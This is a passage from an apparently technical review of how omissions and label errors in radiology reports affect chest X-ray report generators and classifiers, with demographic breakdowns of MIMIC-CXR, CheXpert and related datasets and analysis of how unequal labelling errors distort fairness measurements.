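The radiologist also saw only the impression. In one study, the findings section mentioned an enlarged heart but the impression did not, so Cardiomegaly got a negative label. This affects a generator if its developers train it on impressions or score it with labels taken from them. Using the findings instead helps only somewhat. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label MIMIC-CXR images, and agreement (kappa) between those image readings and the findings was 0.45 for pleural effusion (0.35 with the impressions), 0.21 for lung opacity (0.13), 0.17 for atelectasis (0.13) and 0.08 for consolidation (0.06).

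Knowledge of earlier scans can also lead a radiologist to report findings that readers of the current image alone do not mark. One impression begins with "decreased pulmonary edema", which the radiologist could write only after comparing the image with an earlier one. The panel had only the current image and saw no edema. Jain and colleagues found similar wording, such as "trace residual", in many reports of effusions that the panel did not mark. The report may well be right in these cases. But a generator that receives no earlier study also has only the current image, and training on such text can teach it to invent comparisons.

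Intensive care patients have many X-rays in a row, often to check a tube or catheter, and radiologists may not mention an enlarged heart again unless it has changed. One bedside report describes only an opacity at the base of the left lung, although the panel also marked Cardiomegaly. The panel may have overcalled some of the 101 missing cases, since the heart looks larger in an AP view. Still, omitting unchanged findings directly affects report generators, because they train on these images and their incomplete reports.

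Finally, radiologists make mistakes. One report left out a pleural effusion that the reviewing radiologist could see, and in other studies the finding was borderline. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), an evaluation of a report generator called MAIRA-X, radiologists found sentence errors in 11.0% of the original reports and 12.3% of the generated ones. Including omissions, the original reports averaged 0.22 errors each, of which 0.03 were critical. Such mistakes also enter a generator's training text, though scattered errors probably do less harm than consistent omissions.

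Some of what a report omits can be guessed from the rest of it. Jain and colleagues built a labeller, VisualCheXbert, to do this. They trained an image classifier on CheXpert, ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images, and trained a BERT model to predict the classifier's output from the impression alone. A regression step then turned the predictions into labels. These labels had an average F1 of 0.68 against the panel, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeller and 0.47 to 0.56 for the radiologist who labelled the reports.

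Much of VisualCheXbert's gain comes from Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.73. F1 for pleural effusion did not improve. Jain and colleagues fitted the regression step to the panel's labels for the test set, leaving out one study at a time. When they used simple thresholds instead, the average F1 was 0.61. Although VisualCheXbert's labels produced better image classifiers, it is a poor choice for scoring report generators because it can assign a report a condition that the report does not mention.

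### The same gap at other hospitals

Fytas and colleagues repeated the comparison on 650 studies from Cambridge, England. Two radiologists labelled the images and, separately, the reports, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the images. Of the 794 positive image readings, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. Atelectasis was mostly missing from the reports. Consolidation showed the opposite pattern, and 93 of its 148 positive report labels were not positive on the image. Radiologists often need the patient's history to tell consolidation from other opacities, and the image readers did not have that history.

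In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labeled the images of 1,000 studies and another group labeled the reports.

| Category | Positive on image | Positive in report | Share of image positives found in report | Share of report positives confirmed on image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 67% | 72% |
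| Cardiomegaly | 121 | 37 | 11% | 35% |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 63% | 36% |
| Foreign body or device | 186 | 81 | 43% | 98% |

Their main explanation is that radiologists leave out findings that need no action, such as devices, unchanged findings and age-related wear of the spine. The device row fits this explanation well, since the reports mention fewer than half of the devices, but the devices they do mention are almost always present.

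Agreement in the first row is slightly worse than chance. The two groups disagreed about whether the study was normal in 433 of 1,000 cases. With so many abnormal studies in the sample, random labels would have disagreed in about 417, so kappa is slightly negative. Omissions alone cannot explain this, because in 194 of the disagreements, the report was labelled abnormal but the image looked normal to the readers. The two groups probably had different ideas of what counts as abnormal.

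The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, the consensus of three radiologists on 1,344 images from ChestX-ray14 matched the original radiologist's normal-or-abnormal label in 98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.97. The individual readers agreed with each other on about 95% of the images, so the sample was probably easy, whereas Olatunji and colleagues describe their sample as challenging.

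For heart size, a measurement can replace the image readers. The cardiothoracic ratio is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues used a program to measure this ratio on 246,904 PA images from Emory University, and counted a ratio above 0.55 as cardiomegaly. About 17% of the images exceeded this threshold. The CheXpert labeller gave a positive label to only a quarter of these, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to about 43%. The difference suggests that the older CheXpert labeller missed many reports that described an enlarged heart. But even Llama gave no positive label to more than half of the images above the threshold.

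These were PA images, so neither the magnified heart of an AP view nor reporting habits in intensive care can explain most of the gap. However, a heart that looks wide on an X-ray is not always diseased, and a shallow breath can raise the cardiothoracic ratio, so some of these radiologists may have had good reason not to call the heart enlarged.

### How well do radiologists agree about the image?

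Image readings vary too. *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Abdalla and Fine, 2023) compared the labels that eight radiologists gave the CheXpert test images. According to *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), the radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time on pneumothorax and support devices, but much less often on pneumonia and consolidation.

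Agreement is high for both devices and pneumothorax, but the figure for devices is more impressive. About half of the images show a device, so two readers guessing at random would agree only about half the time. Fewer than 50 of the 500 images show a pneumothorax, so most of the agreement on pneumothorax comes from images without one.

Pneumonia is hard to label because it is a diagnosis, and the readers had no information about symptoms or blood tests. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* describes a similar pattern among six radiologists labelling 100 chest X-rays. They agreed most on broad, descriptive labels, and the less experienced radiologists found specific, interpretive labels difficult.

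In the Cambridge data, kappa between the two radiologists who read the images was only 0.15 for atelectasis, compared with 0.67 for pleural effusion. When the same two radiologists labelled reports, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94. Labels from reports are much more reproducible than image readings, but this agreement shows only that the radiologists understand the text in the same way. Both will miss a finding that the report leaves out.

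### How a generator learns to omit

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) directly studied omissions by report generators in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. They first had two radiologists review CheXpert images, and searched both the findings and impression sections of each report.

| Condition | Seen on image but not mentioned in report | Not mentioned in report but seen on image |
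|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

By the estimates in the last column, treating a blank label as "absent" is wrong between 7% and 20% of the time. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it probable.

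They then tested how omissions affect a model. They took CheXpert studies with a confirmed presence or absence of effusion or cardiomegaly, and removed the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports. They trained MedGemma on pairs of reports that differed only in whether they mentioned the finding, and it learned to prefer the version that matched the altered data. The model's sensitivity fell steadily as the share of removed findings rose. The experiment used preference training, but ordinary training on reports should have the same weakness, because it also rewards the model for reproducing the omission.

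Their remedy treats an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent. For each finding, the model minimises

loss = α × M + U − α × O

α is the true share of images with the finding. M is the penalty, averaged over studies that report the finding, for not preferring the version that mentions it. U is the penalty, averaged over all studies, for not preferring the version that omits it. U wrongly pushes the model towards omission when the finding is present, so the formula subtracts α × O, where O is the same penalty as U but averaged only over studies that report the finding. With this correction, sensitivity stayed at about 0.76 even when 30% of the findings were missing.

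The correction assumes that reported and unreported cases look alike. This assumption did not hold for cardiomegaly in the real Stanford data, probably because radiologists omit mild cases more often, and the correction did not improve on the uncorrected method for that condition. Across all three conditions combined, the corrected models recovered more omitted findings, but the test set of 500 images was too small to show how consistent the gain is.

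### Losing marks for a true finding

Omissions in the reference reports also distort the scores of report generators. Of the 32 enlarged hearts in the Stanford review, 18 had reports that mentioned heart size. If all 18 reports described the heart as enlarged, a generator that correctly reports all 32 would get 18 true positives and 14 false positives, for an F1 of 0.72. A generator that reports only those 18 would get 1.0. Developers who choose models by this score, or use it as a training reward, will favour the second generator.

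A reference report can also change the ranking of report generators without leaving out any disease. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used a language model to rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found only six with differences that could change a patient's treatment. On MIMIC-CXR, condensing the normal findings moved the generator CheXOne from third place to first under RadCliQ, the default score on ReXrank, and Libra from first to second, even though the generated reports were the same. Jeong and colleagues point out that a sparse reference cannot confirm the details in a fuller report, and recommend scoring models against several equivalent versions.

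### Reports or image readings?

The radiologist's report is the natural reference for a generator meant to write what a radiologist would write. The radiologist knew why the doctor had ordered the X-ray and often had earlier images to compare. A useful report also leaves out some findings, since a doctor checking the position of a breathing tube may not want a list of old calcifications. These omissions make the report the wrong reference for testing whether a generator detects what is visible.

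Choosing image readings or report labels as the reference can change which image classifier ranks first. In the Cambridge data, the classifier that ranked first for consolidation against the image readings ranked 13th against the report labels. Fytas and colleagues do not consider either reference better in general, and recommend choosing one for each condition and use. Label scores for report generators use the same kinds of labels, so they probably have the same problem.

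Several experts should read each image, since single readers differ so much. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021) argue for combining expert opinions while considering the clinical context. They compared individual readings, majority votes and panel discussions on 1,100 images.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published a benchmark of this kind in January 2026, described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026). Wei and colleagues started from 13,735 studies that had not been public before. Language models extracted findings from the reports and mapped them to 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists then reviewed 1,000 of the studies, three per study, and said whether they agreed with the suggested labels. In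 619 studies, a majority of the three reviewers did not fully agree. From the other 381, Wei and colleagues chose 200, favouring rare conditions and studies with several findings. They released 100 and kept 100 for independent tests.

This benchmark is a better check on visible findings than labels from reports alone, but its readings are not independent of the suggested labels, which the radiologists saw next to the image and which may have influenced them. Kappas were above 0.7 for most conditions, but Wei and colleagues compared each reader with a majority that included the reader's own vote, which raises kappa. Even so, kappa for airspace opacity was only 0.48. The benchmark also keeps only studies on which at least two readers fully agreed, which removes many of the hard cases. And because it consists of labels, a generated report must go through a labeller before anyone can score it.

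Another option is to score the generated report directly against the image, without a reference report. *RadRef* (2026) presents such a score and tests it on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies in which two radiologists had marked errors in both the original and the generated report. The score matched the radiologists' judgment of which report was better in 63% of studies, or 68.5% with a more robust setting, where chance would give 50%. For omissions, the score's rank correlation with the radiologists was 0.30. The two radiologists' correlation with each other was only 0.39, so radiologists looking at the same image often disagree about what a report has left out.

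## Who is in the datasets, and what is recorded about them?

Most images in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are of white adults, and more than half are of people aged 60 or over. Men account for 52% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 59% in CheXpert, although MIMIC-CXR probably has slightly more female patients than male. Both datasets include almost no children. IU X-ray does not include patient details.

The figures below come from several papers. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* counts images by sex and race. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports percentages by age band. These must also be percentages of images, because the paper's sex percentages match the first paper's image counts almost exactly. Chambon and colleagues show the demographics of CheXpert Plus only as plots, so the CheXpert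 Plus column uses figures for the original CheXpert images, nearly all of which are also in CheXpert Plus.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | IU X-ray | ReXGradient-160K (training split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages count | Images | Images | No figures | Patients or studies, not stated |
| Women / men | 48% / 52% | 41% / 59% | – | 49.5% / 49.0% |
| Sex unknown | None in these counts | None in these counts | – | 1.5% |
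| Age | 18–40: 15%; 40–60: 32%; 60–80: 39%; over 80: 13% | 18–40: 14%; 40–60: 31%; 60–80: 39%; over 80: 16% | – | 0–20: 17%; 20–40: 19%; 40–60: 25%; 60–80: 26%; over 80: 13% |
| Images from ages 0–18 | 0 | 103 | – | No separate figure |
| Race | White 61%, Black 16%, Asian 3%, other 20% | White 56%, Black 5%, Asian 10%, other 28% | – | Field exists, no figures |

"Other" probably includes patients whose race the hospital never recorded, because every image in the counts belongs to one of the four groups. The definition of "Other" also varies between papers. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues put 38% of CheXpert images in that category because they included Asian patients in it, who account for more than 23,000 images.

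A generator trained only on the Boston and Stanford data learns from practically no X-rays of children. ReXGradient does include children, although its youngest age band also includes some adults. Rafferty and Rajan describe ChestX-ray14 as adults only, but the image counts show 5,402 images from patients aged 0–18, about 5% of the dataset.

Chambon and colleagues list IU X-ray as having no metadata, so a score on it cannot be split by sex, age or race.

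### Patients, studies and images

Sicker patients have more X-rays, so any group with more severe illness makes up a larger share of a dataset when researchers count images instead of patients. For example, in a hypothetical dataset of two patients, a woman with a cough has one study with two images, and a man in intensive care has 20 bedside studies with one image each. Men are then half of the patients, 95% of the studies and 91% of the images.

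In CheXpert, men make up a larger share of the images than of the patients. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used 127,118 images from 42,884 patients, 55% of whom were men. A companion paper, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), counts the same sample by image, and 59% of the images are of men. The share is higher because the men had an average of 3.2 images each and the women 2.7.

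In MIMIC-CXR, which sex is in the majority may depend on whether patients or images are counted. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* that 52.2% of 60,518 patients with frontal images were female. Women account for 47.8% of all images in the dataset. The samples differ slightly because Kim and colleagues left out lateral views. The female share of patients is also exactly the male share of images, so the labels could have been swapped, but taking more images per man than per woman would produce the same pattern.

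Kim and colleagues warn that image counts give too much weight to frequently imaged, typically sicker patients. They checked their own results with two methods that make each patient count once, drawing one random image per patient and weighting each image by 1 divided by the patient's number of images. For the text used to train a report generator, the study is the more natural unit because each study has one report.

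### How filtering changes the balance

Most papers use only part of a dataset. They select a view, a set of conditions or patients with complete records, and each selection can change which patients are included.

| Dataset | Sample | Unit | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | All | Images | 59.4% |
| CheXpert | Asian, Black and white patients | Patients | 55.1% |
| CheXpert | The same patients | Images | 58.8% |
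| CheXpert | PA view, six labels | Probably images | 65.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR | All | Images | 52.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Patients with frontal views | Patients | 47.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Training set for a report generator | Image–report pairs | 49.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Images from a hospital stay | Images | 55.0% |

The 65.6% share of men comes from Rafferty and Rajan's PA-only sample of CheXpert. Repeat imaging in intensive care can't explain it, because a PA-only sample leaves out the bedside images. Rafferty and Rajan also kept only six labels and removed some images from the more common classes, so it is unclear which step raised the share of men. Their sample is also younger, with 32% over 65, while 55% of all CheXpert images come from patients aged 60 or over.

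Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues created the hospital-stay sample because they needed records of deaths and length of stay. Compared with the full MIMIC-CXR, the sample has a larger share of men, a larger share of white patients (67% versus 61%) and a smaller share of people under 40 (11% versus 15%).

Filtering by race has a larger effect and makes both datasets look much whiter than they are. Glocker and colleagues kept only Asian, Black and white patients. In their sample, white patients account for 78% of CheXpert images, compared with 56% in the full dataset, and 77% of MIMIC-CXR images, compared with 61% in the full dataset.

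The excluded patients also seem healthier. For one analysis, Kim and colleagues kept only Black and white patients, which removed a third of the patients but only a fifth of the images. The remaining patients had about 4.5 images each, compared with about 2.5 for those excluded. In the full MIMIC-CXR, half of the images in the "Other" group have the No Finding label, compared with 35% for white patients. One possible reason for the difference in image counts is that the hospital has more information about patients who return often. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for body mass index, which is available for 70% of patients but 79% of images.

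### Where the attributes come from

MIMIC-CXR's own files contain images, reports and labels. To get age, sex and race, researchers have to use the patient number, subject_id, to link them to MIMIC-IV, a separate database of de-identified records from the same hospital. MIMIC-IV also has diagnosis codes, which Kim and colleagues used to identify 20 other conditions, such as heart failure and diabetes. They counted a condition as present if its code appeared on any of the patient's admissions, even one after the X-ray, and as absent otherwise. A patient treated for diabetes at another hospital could therefore be counted as not having it.

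Some researchers miss the link. Rafferty and Rajan state that age and sex are not available in MIMIC-CXR and leave the dataset out of their subgroup analysis. Yet one of the reports they print lists the patient's sex as "F", with the age blanked out, and another describes a "female" patient.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, used the link to study report generators. They state that the recorded age is the patient's age at first admission. For a patient X-rayed over several years, that age is too low for the later X-rays unless the researcher adds the years since that admission.

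Besides age, sex, race and insurance type, CheXpert Plus records each patient's ethnicity and body mass index, whether the patient has died, and whether they need an interpreter. The insurance entry shows the patient's status in February 2024, although the X-rays date from 2002 to 2017. A 50-year-old with private insurance in 2005 would have been about 69 by then, and old enough for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The entry is therefore a poor indicator of a patient's income or access to care at the time of the X-ray. Stanford also replaced 5,206 age numbers in the reports with invented ones to protect privacy, so researchers should take age from the data field, not the text.

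Zhang and colleagues' ReXGradient dataset includes fields for sex, age, weight and ethnic group. The field names match those in DICOM headers, the information that hospital software stores with each image, so the entries probably come from those headers.

### What the race and sex fields leave out

Papers on MIMIC-CXR generally describe race as self-reported, but it comes from hospital records, and a patient's entry can differ from one admission to the next. Kim and colleagues used each patient's most frequent entry, ignoring "Unknown", and then merged the categories into White, Black, Asian and Other. A different rule could put the same patient in another group.

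Broad categories also obscure differences among patients. None of these breakdowns has a Hispanic category, although CheXpert Plus records ethnicity separately from race. "Asian" combines people with roots in China, India and the Philippines. "Other" combines people who may have nothing else in common, so a score for that group is hard to interpret.

The sex counts for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert have two categories, male and female. They don't show whether these categories mean sex at birth, legal sex or gender identity, and they have no category for intersex patients. Researchers can't use the counts to identify transgender patients, whose hormone treatment or chest surgery may change what an X-ray shows.

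### Errors in the metadata

In MIMIC-CXR, 421 reports, or 0.18%, refer to the patient's sex inconsistently. Dictation slips and reused text are likely causes, but some of these patients may be transgender. The rate is too low to affect a comparison of all women with all men. The inconsistencies matter more for a model trained to generate reports, which can learn to write "he" about a woman.

About 4% of MIMIC-CXR images have no view label, and another 1,054 (0.28%) have a wrong one. Selecting only images labeled PA therefore misses some PA images and may include a few from other views.

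Researchers also introduce errors when they report demographics. In their table of the MIMIC-CXR data, Chen and colleagues count 46,336 patients under 65 (54.67%) and 55,902 aged 65 or older (45.32%). The percentages are swapped, because 55,902 is 54.7% of the 102,238 total. These can't all be different patients, since MIMIC-CXR has only 65,379, so they are probably image–report pairs. The mistake carries over into their argument. They cite a smaller number of training cases as one reason why generated reports for older patients share fewer words with the reference reports, but their counts show that older patients have more training cases.

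### Do the datasets match the hospitals' populations?

Black patients account for 16% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, while about a fifth of Boston's residents were Black in the 2020 census. Asian patients account for 10% of the images in CheXpert, while nearly two-fifths of the residents of Santa Clara County, where Stanford Hospital is, were Asian in the same census. Some Asian patients may be in CheXpert's "Other" group, but almost all of that group would have to be Asian to close the gap.

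This comparison is rough because large teaching hospitals treat people from well outside their city or county, and people who need chest X-rays are older than the general population. The CheXpert images also predate the census by up to 17 years. A better comparison would use all patients each hospital treated in the same years, broken down by age and sex.

A dataset that perfectly matched the hospital's X-ray patients could still leave out people who should have had an X-ray. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues cite research in which Black patients in US emergency departments were less likely than white patients to receive diagnostic imaging, after adjustment for other differences.

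### Why an even total can hide an uneven dataset

Zhang and colleagues list age and sex separately for ReXGradient, so women and men could be unevenly represented within age groups even though the overall split is nearly even. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, but 300 of the women and only 100 of the men are over 80, women make up three-quarters of the oldest group.

The same problem arises among the images labeled positive for a single disease. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues report how often each group has a positive label, so readers can calculate each group's share of the positive images.

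| Group | All images | Labelled pneumothorax | Labelled fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, MIMIC-CXR | 48% | 39% | 42% |
| Women, CheXpert | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| Black patients, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| Black patients, CheXpert | 5% | 4% | 3% |

Women make up close to half of MIMIC-CXR but well under half of its pneumothorax cases. Only about 435 of the 376,206 images in MIMIC-CXR come from Black patients and have a positive fracture label, and CheXpert has about 290 such images. The number of patients must be lower, since some have several images. Labelling errors make all these figures approximate.

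In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, racial groups also differ in sex and age. Women account for 60% of the images from Black patients but 43% of those from white patients, and the Black patients are about five years younger on average. A comparison by race in this sample is therefore partly a comparison by sex and age. Age matters because 63% of MIMIC-CXR images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the No Finding label, compared with 23% of those from patients over 80.

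The sex ratio can also differ by view. Women account for 41% of all CheXpert images but only 34% of Rafferty and Rajan's PA sample. Part of that drop may come from their other filters, but the overall sex ratio is still not a reliable estimate of the ratio within one view.

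## Are label errors more common in some age groups or in one sex?

Labels are wrong more often for older patients. Two studies of report text found this, one using MIMIC-CXR and the other using both MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray. There is much less reason to think labels are worse for one sex, since a direct comparison found no significant difference between women and men. Uneven label errors can make a model look unfair when it works equally well for two groups, or hide a real difference in how well it works for them.

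### The No Finding audit

Classifiers trained to predict No Finding on MIMIC-CXR do worst on the oldest patients. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues checked whether label errors contributed by having a radiologist on their team read 1,200 reports that the CheXpert labeller had marked as No Finding. The sample had about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnic group (white, Black or other). The radiologist, who saw only the report text, found that only 64.1% of the reports described a normal study.

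Accuracy did not differ significantly between women and men or between ethnic groups. The audit included about 600 reports for each sex, which gives a margin of error of around 5 percentage points on the difference between them. A large difference is therefore unlikely, but the audit could easily have missed a small one. The margin is over 9 points for comparisons between smaller groups, such as Black women and white men.

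Label accuracy differed significantly by age. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The classifiers' performance followed a similar pattern, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that inaccurate labels may be one cause of the poor results in the oldest group.

This can happen even if the labeller processes older and younger patients' reports equally well. The audit measured the positive predictive value of the No Finding label, which falls as normal studies become rarer, and a smaller share of older patients' studies are normal. Suppose that, at every age, the labeller gives No Finding to 90% of normal reports and mistakenly to 15% of abnormal ones.

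| Per 100 reports (invented numbers) | Aged 18–40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly normal | 60 | 20 |
| Normal and labelled No Finding | 54 | 18 |
| Abnormal but labelled No Finding | 6 | 12 |
| Share of No Finding labels that are correct | 90% | 60% |

Either way, anyone who trains or tests a model on these labels has worse labels for older patients. But the distinction affects the remedy, because a labeller that worked equally well at every age would still produce less reliable No Finding labels for older patients unless it made almost no errors.

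### Four labellers on two datasets

Santomartino and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*, measured errors across 14 labels. Three radiologists labelled 692 MIMIC-CXR reports and 3,665 reports from Indiana. The team had selected the MIMIC-CXR reports to balance age, sex, and race and ethnicity. They compared the radiologists' labels with those from four programs: the CheXpert labeller, a neural network called RadReportAnnotator, a hybrid clinical-text program called cTAKES, and GPT-4. Overall accuracy was between 83% and 94%.

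CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES had their highest error rates in patients over 80, with a mean of 15.8%. Their overall error rates on the two datasets averaged 11% to 12%. GPT-4 did worst on patients aged 60 to 80, with an error rate of 8.3%. That figure probably comes from the Indiana reports or from both datasets pooled, because GPT-4's overall error rate on MIMIC-CXR was higher, at 8.4%. Error rates differed significantly between age groups for every program on both datasets, except RadReportAnnotator on MIMIC-CXR.

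The results for GPT-4 and the older programs are not quite comparable. On MIMIC-CXR, the CheXpert labeler's accuracy is based on 9,688 labels (all 14 for every report), but GPT-4's is based on only 7,336. If the missing labels were harder than average, GPT-4's advantage is smaller than it appears.

Santomartino and colleagues also had the ages and sexes of the Indiana patients, 1,963 of whom were female. The public release lacks these details, so the team probably got them from another source.

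There is less evidence on children. Dillman, Hayatghaibi and colleagues (2025) compared CheXpert, CheXbert and four commercial systems on reports of children's chest X-rays, and said that independent tests of this kind are scarce. This matters for anyone who runs these labellers on the younger patients in ReXGradient, but hardly matters for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which include almost no children.

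### Why older patients' reports are harder to label

A report on an 85-year-old might include the sentence "Stable cardiomegaly with decreased left effusion, although superimposed pneumonia cannot be excluded." A labeller has to identify three conditions, mark pneumonia as uncertain, and recognise that a "decreased" effusion is still present. A report on a healthy 25-year-old may contain no phrase harder to label than "no pneumonia".

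Mentioning more conditions in a report can by itself raise the error rate. Suppose a labeller misclassifies 5% of the conditions a report mentions and makes no mistakes on conditions it leaves out. Over 14 labels, its error rate is 0.7% for a report that mentions two conditions and 2.9% for one that mentions eight. Older patients' reports probably also contain more hedging, because several diseases can produce the same shadow, and more comparisons with earlier X-rays, because these patients have had more of them.

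The labeller's rule for No Finding probably adds to the problem, because it ignores abnormalities outside the 12 listed conditions, such as a calcified aorta, a worn spine or a hiatus hernia, which are all more common in old age.

Neither study tested these explanations separately. Zhang and colleagues also point out that when a patient has several diseases, the report is harder to label for the radiologist as well as for the program, so some of the apparent errors in the oldest group may be the radiologist's.

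### How unequal errors create a false gap

Suppose a classifier has true sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* (the share of non-cases that it wrongly calls positive), and a share *p* of a group's positive labels is correct. A test on these labels treats every positive label as a true case. The classifier detects the real cases among them at rate *s* and calls the others positive at rate *f*, so

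measured sensitivity = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a classifier has a true sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both younger and older patients. If 80% of the positive labels are correct for younger patients, measured sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If only 60% are correct for older patients, it is 58%. The 16-point gap is due entirely to label errors. The size of this false gap is the difference between the groups' shares of correct positive labels, multiplied by the difference between true sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so it is larger for a more accurate classifier.

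Wrong negative labels distort the measured false-positive rate in the same way. If a share *q* of the negative labels is correct,

measured false-positive rate = q × f + (1 − q) × s

This formula matters for No Finding, where a false positive is a sick patient whom the classifier calls healthy. The labeller fails to assign No Finding to some normal reports, for example when it misses the "no" in front of "pneumonia". Young patients have more normal reports, so such mistakes may make up a larger share of their negative labels. If 90% of negative labels were correct for the young and 98% for the old, the same classifier as before would have measured false-positive rates of 18% and 11.6%, and would seem to miss disease more often in the young even if it did not. No Finding audits like that of Zhang and colleagues cannot be used to estimate *q*, because they check only reports that have the label.

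Both formulas assume that, among patients with the same true condition, the classifier's output does not depend on whether the label is right. This assumption is often false. Wrong labels may be more common in borderline cases, where the classifier is also more likely to be wrong. A classifier trained on the labeller's output may also repeat the labeller's mistakes.

### How a real gap can disappear

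In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 200 patients with a disease and 800 without it. All labels are correct in group A, but in group B the labeller has marked 50 of the sick patients as healthy. A classifier that has learned this error detects only 5 of those 50 patients, but 135 of the other 150. A second classifier that has not learned it detects 90% of the sick patients in each group. Both classifiers wrongly call 80 of the 800 healthy patients positive.

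| Classifier | Group | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the error | A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Learned the error | B | 70% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Did not learn it | A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Did not learn it | B | 90% | 90% | 10% | 14.7% |

The first classifier misses many more sick patients in group B, but its measured scores are identical in the two groups. The second performs equally well in both groups but appears to raise too many false alarms in group B, because the test counts 45 correct detections as errors.

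In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) responded to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who had found that classifiers misclassified sick patients as healthy more often in under-served groups. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the training and test labels were equally good because the images came from random splits of the same datasets. If the test labels were good enough to reveal a biased model, the model could not have learned its bias from the training labels. They concluded that this kind of test could not settle whether the classifiers were fair.

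A classifier can learn errors specific to one group only if it can tell from the image who belongs to that group. On chest X-rays it can. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report that classifiers predicted whether a patient was 60 or older with an AUROC of 0.92 on CheXpert and 0.93 on MIMIC-CXR. For sex, the figures were 0.98 and 0.99. They describe what a disease classifier can learn as

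p(label | image) = Σ p(label | image, group) × p(group | image)

where the sum runs over the groups. When the image reveals the group, one term dominates, and the classifier can learn a separate rule for each group, mislabelling included. When it does not, the classifier has to use a blend of the rules, and correct labels from one group help to offset the errors in the other.

They then changed the training labels of 25% of the positive patients in one group to negative, and tested the resulting classifiers on unaltered labels. They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, some of which used skin or eye images. Where the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9, the mislabelling caused no significant loss of accuracy. As the AUROC rose above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group mostly lost little. All six chest X-ray combinations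 were above 0.9. However, the unaltered labels for those six were the datasets' original ones, including whatever errors they already had.

A similar experiment on mammograms suggests that some of the harm from label errors arises when developers set the threshold above which a classifier calls an image positive. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), researchers simulated label errors in the larger of two groups, which differed in the make of scanner. Sensitivity in that group was 0.898 when they set the threshold on correctly labelled images and 0.518 when they set it on mislabelled ones. If chest X-ray classifiers behave similarly, developers could recover much of the lost sensitivity by checking the labels of a small validation set by hand, without relabelling all the training data.

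These experiments used image classifiers. If a report generator is trained only on text, extraction errors affect its label score but not the model itself. When the generated and reference reports both contain "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", the CheXpert labeller may mark both as positive and count a correct detection of pneumonia. If the generator writes "no pneumonia" instead, the same reference label causes a correct report to be scored as a miss. Labeller errors therefore tend to lower a generator's score less if it copies the hospital's phrasing. Many scoring scripts now use CheXbert, which Santomartino and colleagues did not test, so their error rates by age can't be assumed to apply to those scores.

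### What happened when researchers changed the labels

If uneven label errors cause some of the measured gaps, better labels should narrow them. In a 2025 conference study, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained No Finding classifiers on 243,331 frontal MIMIC-CXR images, once with CheXpert labels and once with labels that a language model extracted from the reports. One classifier was an ordinary supervised network. The others used image models, including RadDino and Google's CXR Foundation, that had already been trained on large collections. The table gives the false-positive rate for Black patients minus the rate for white patients, in percentage points.

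| Classifier | CheXpert labels | Language-model labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
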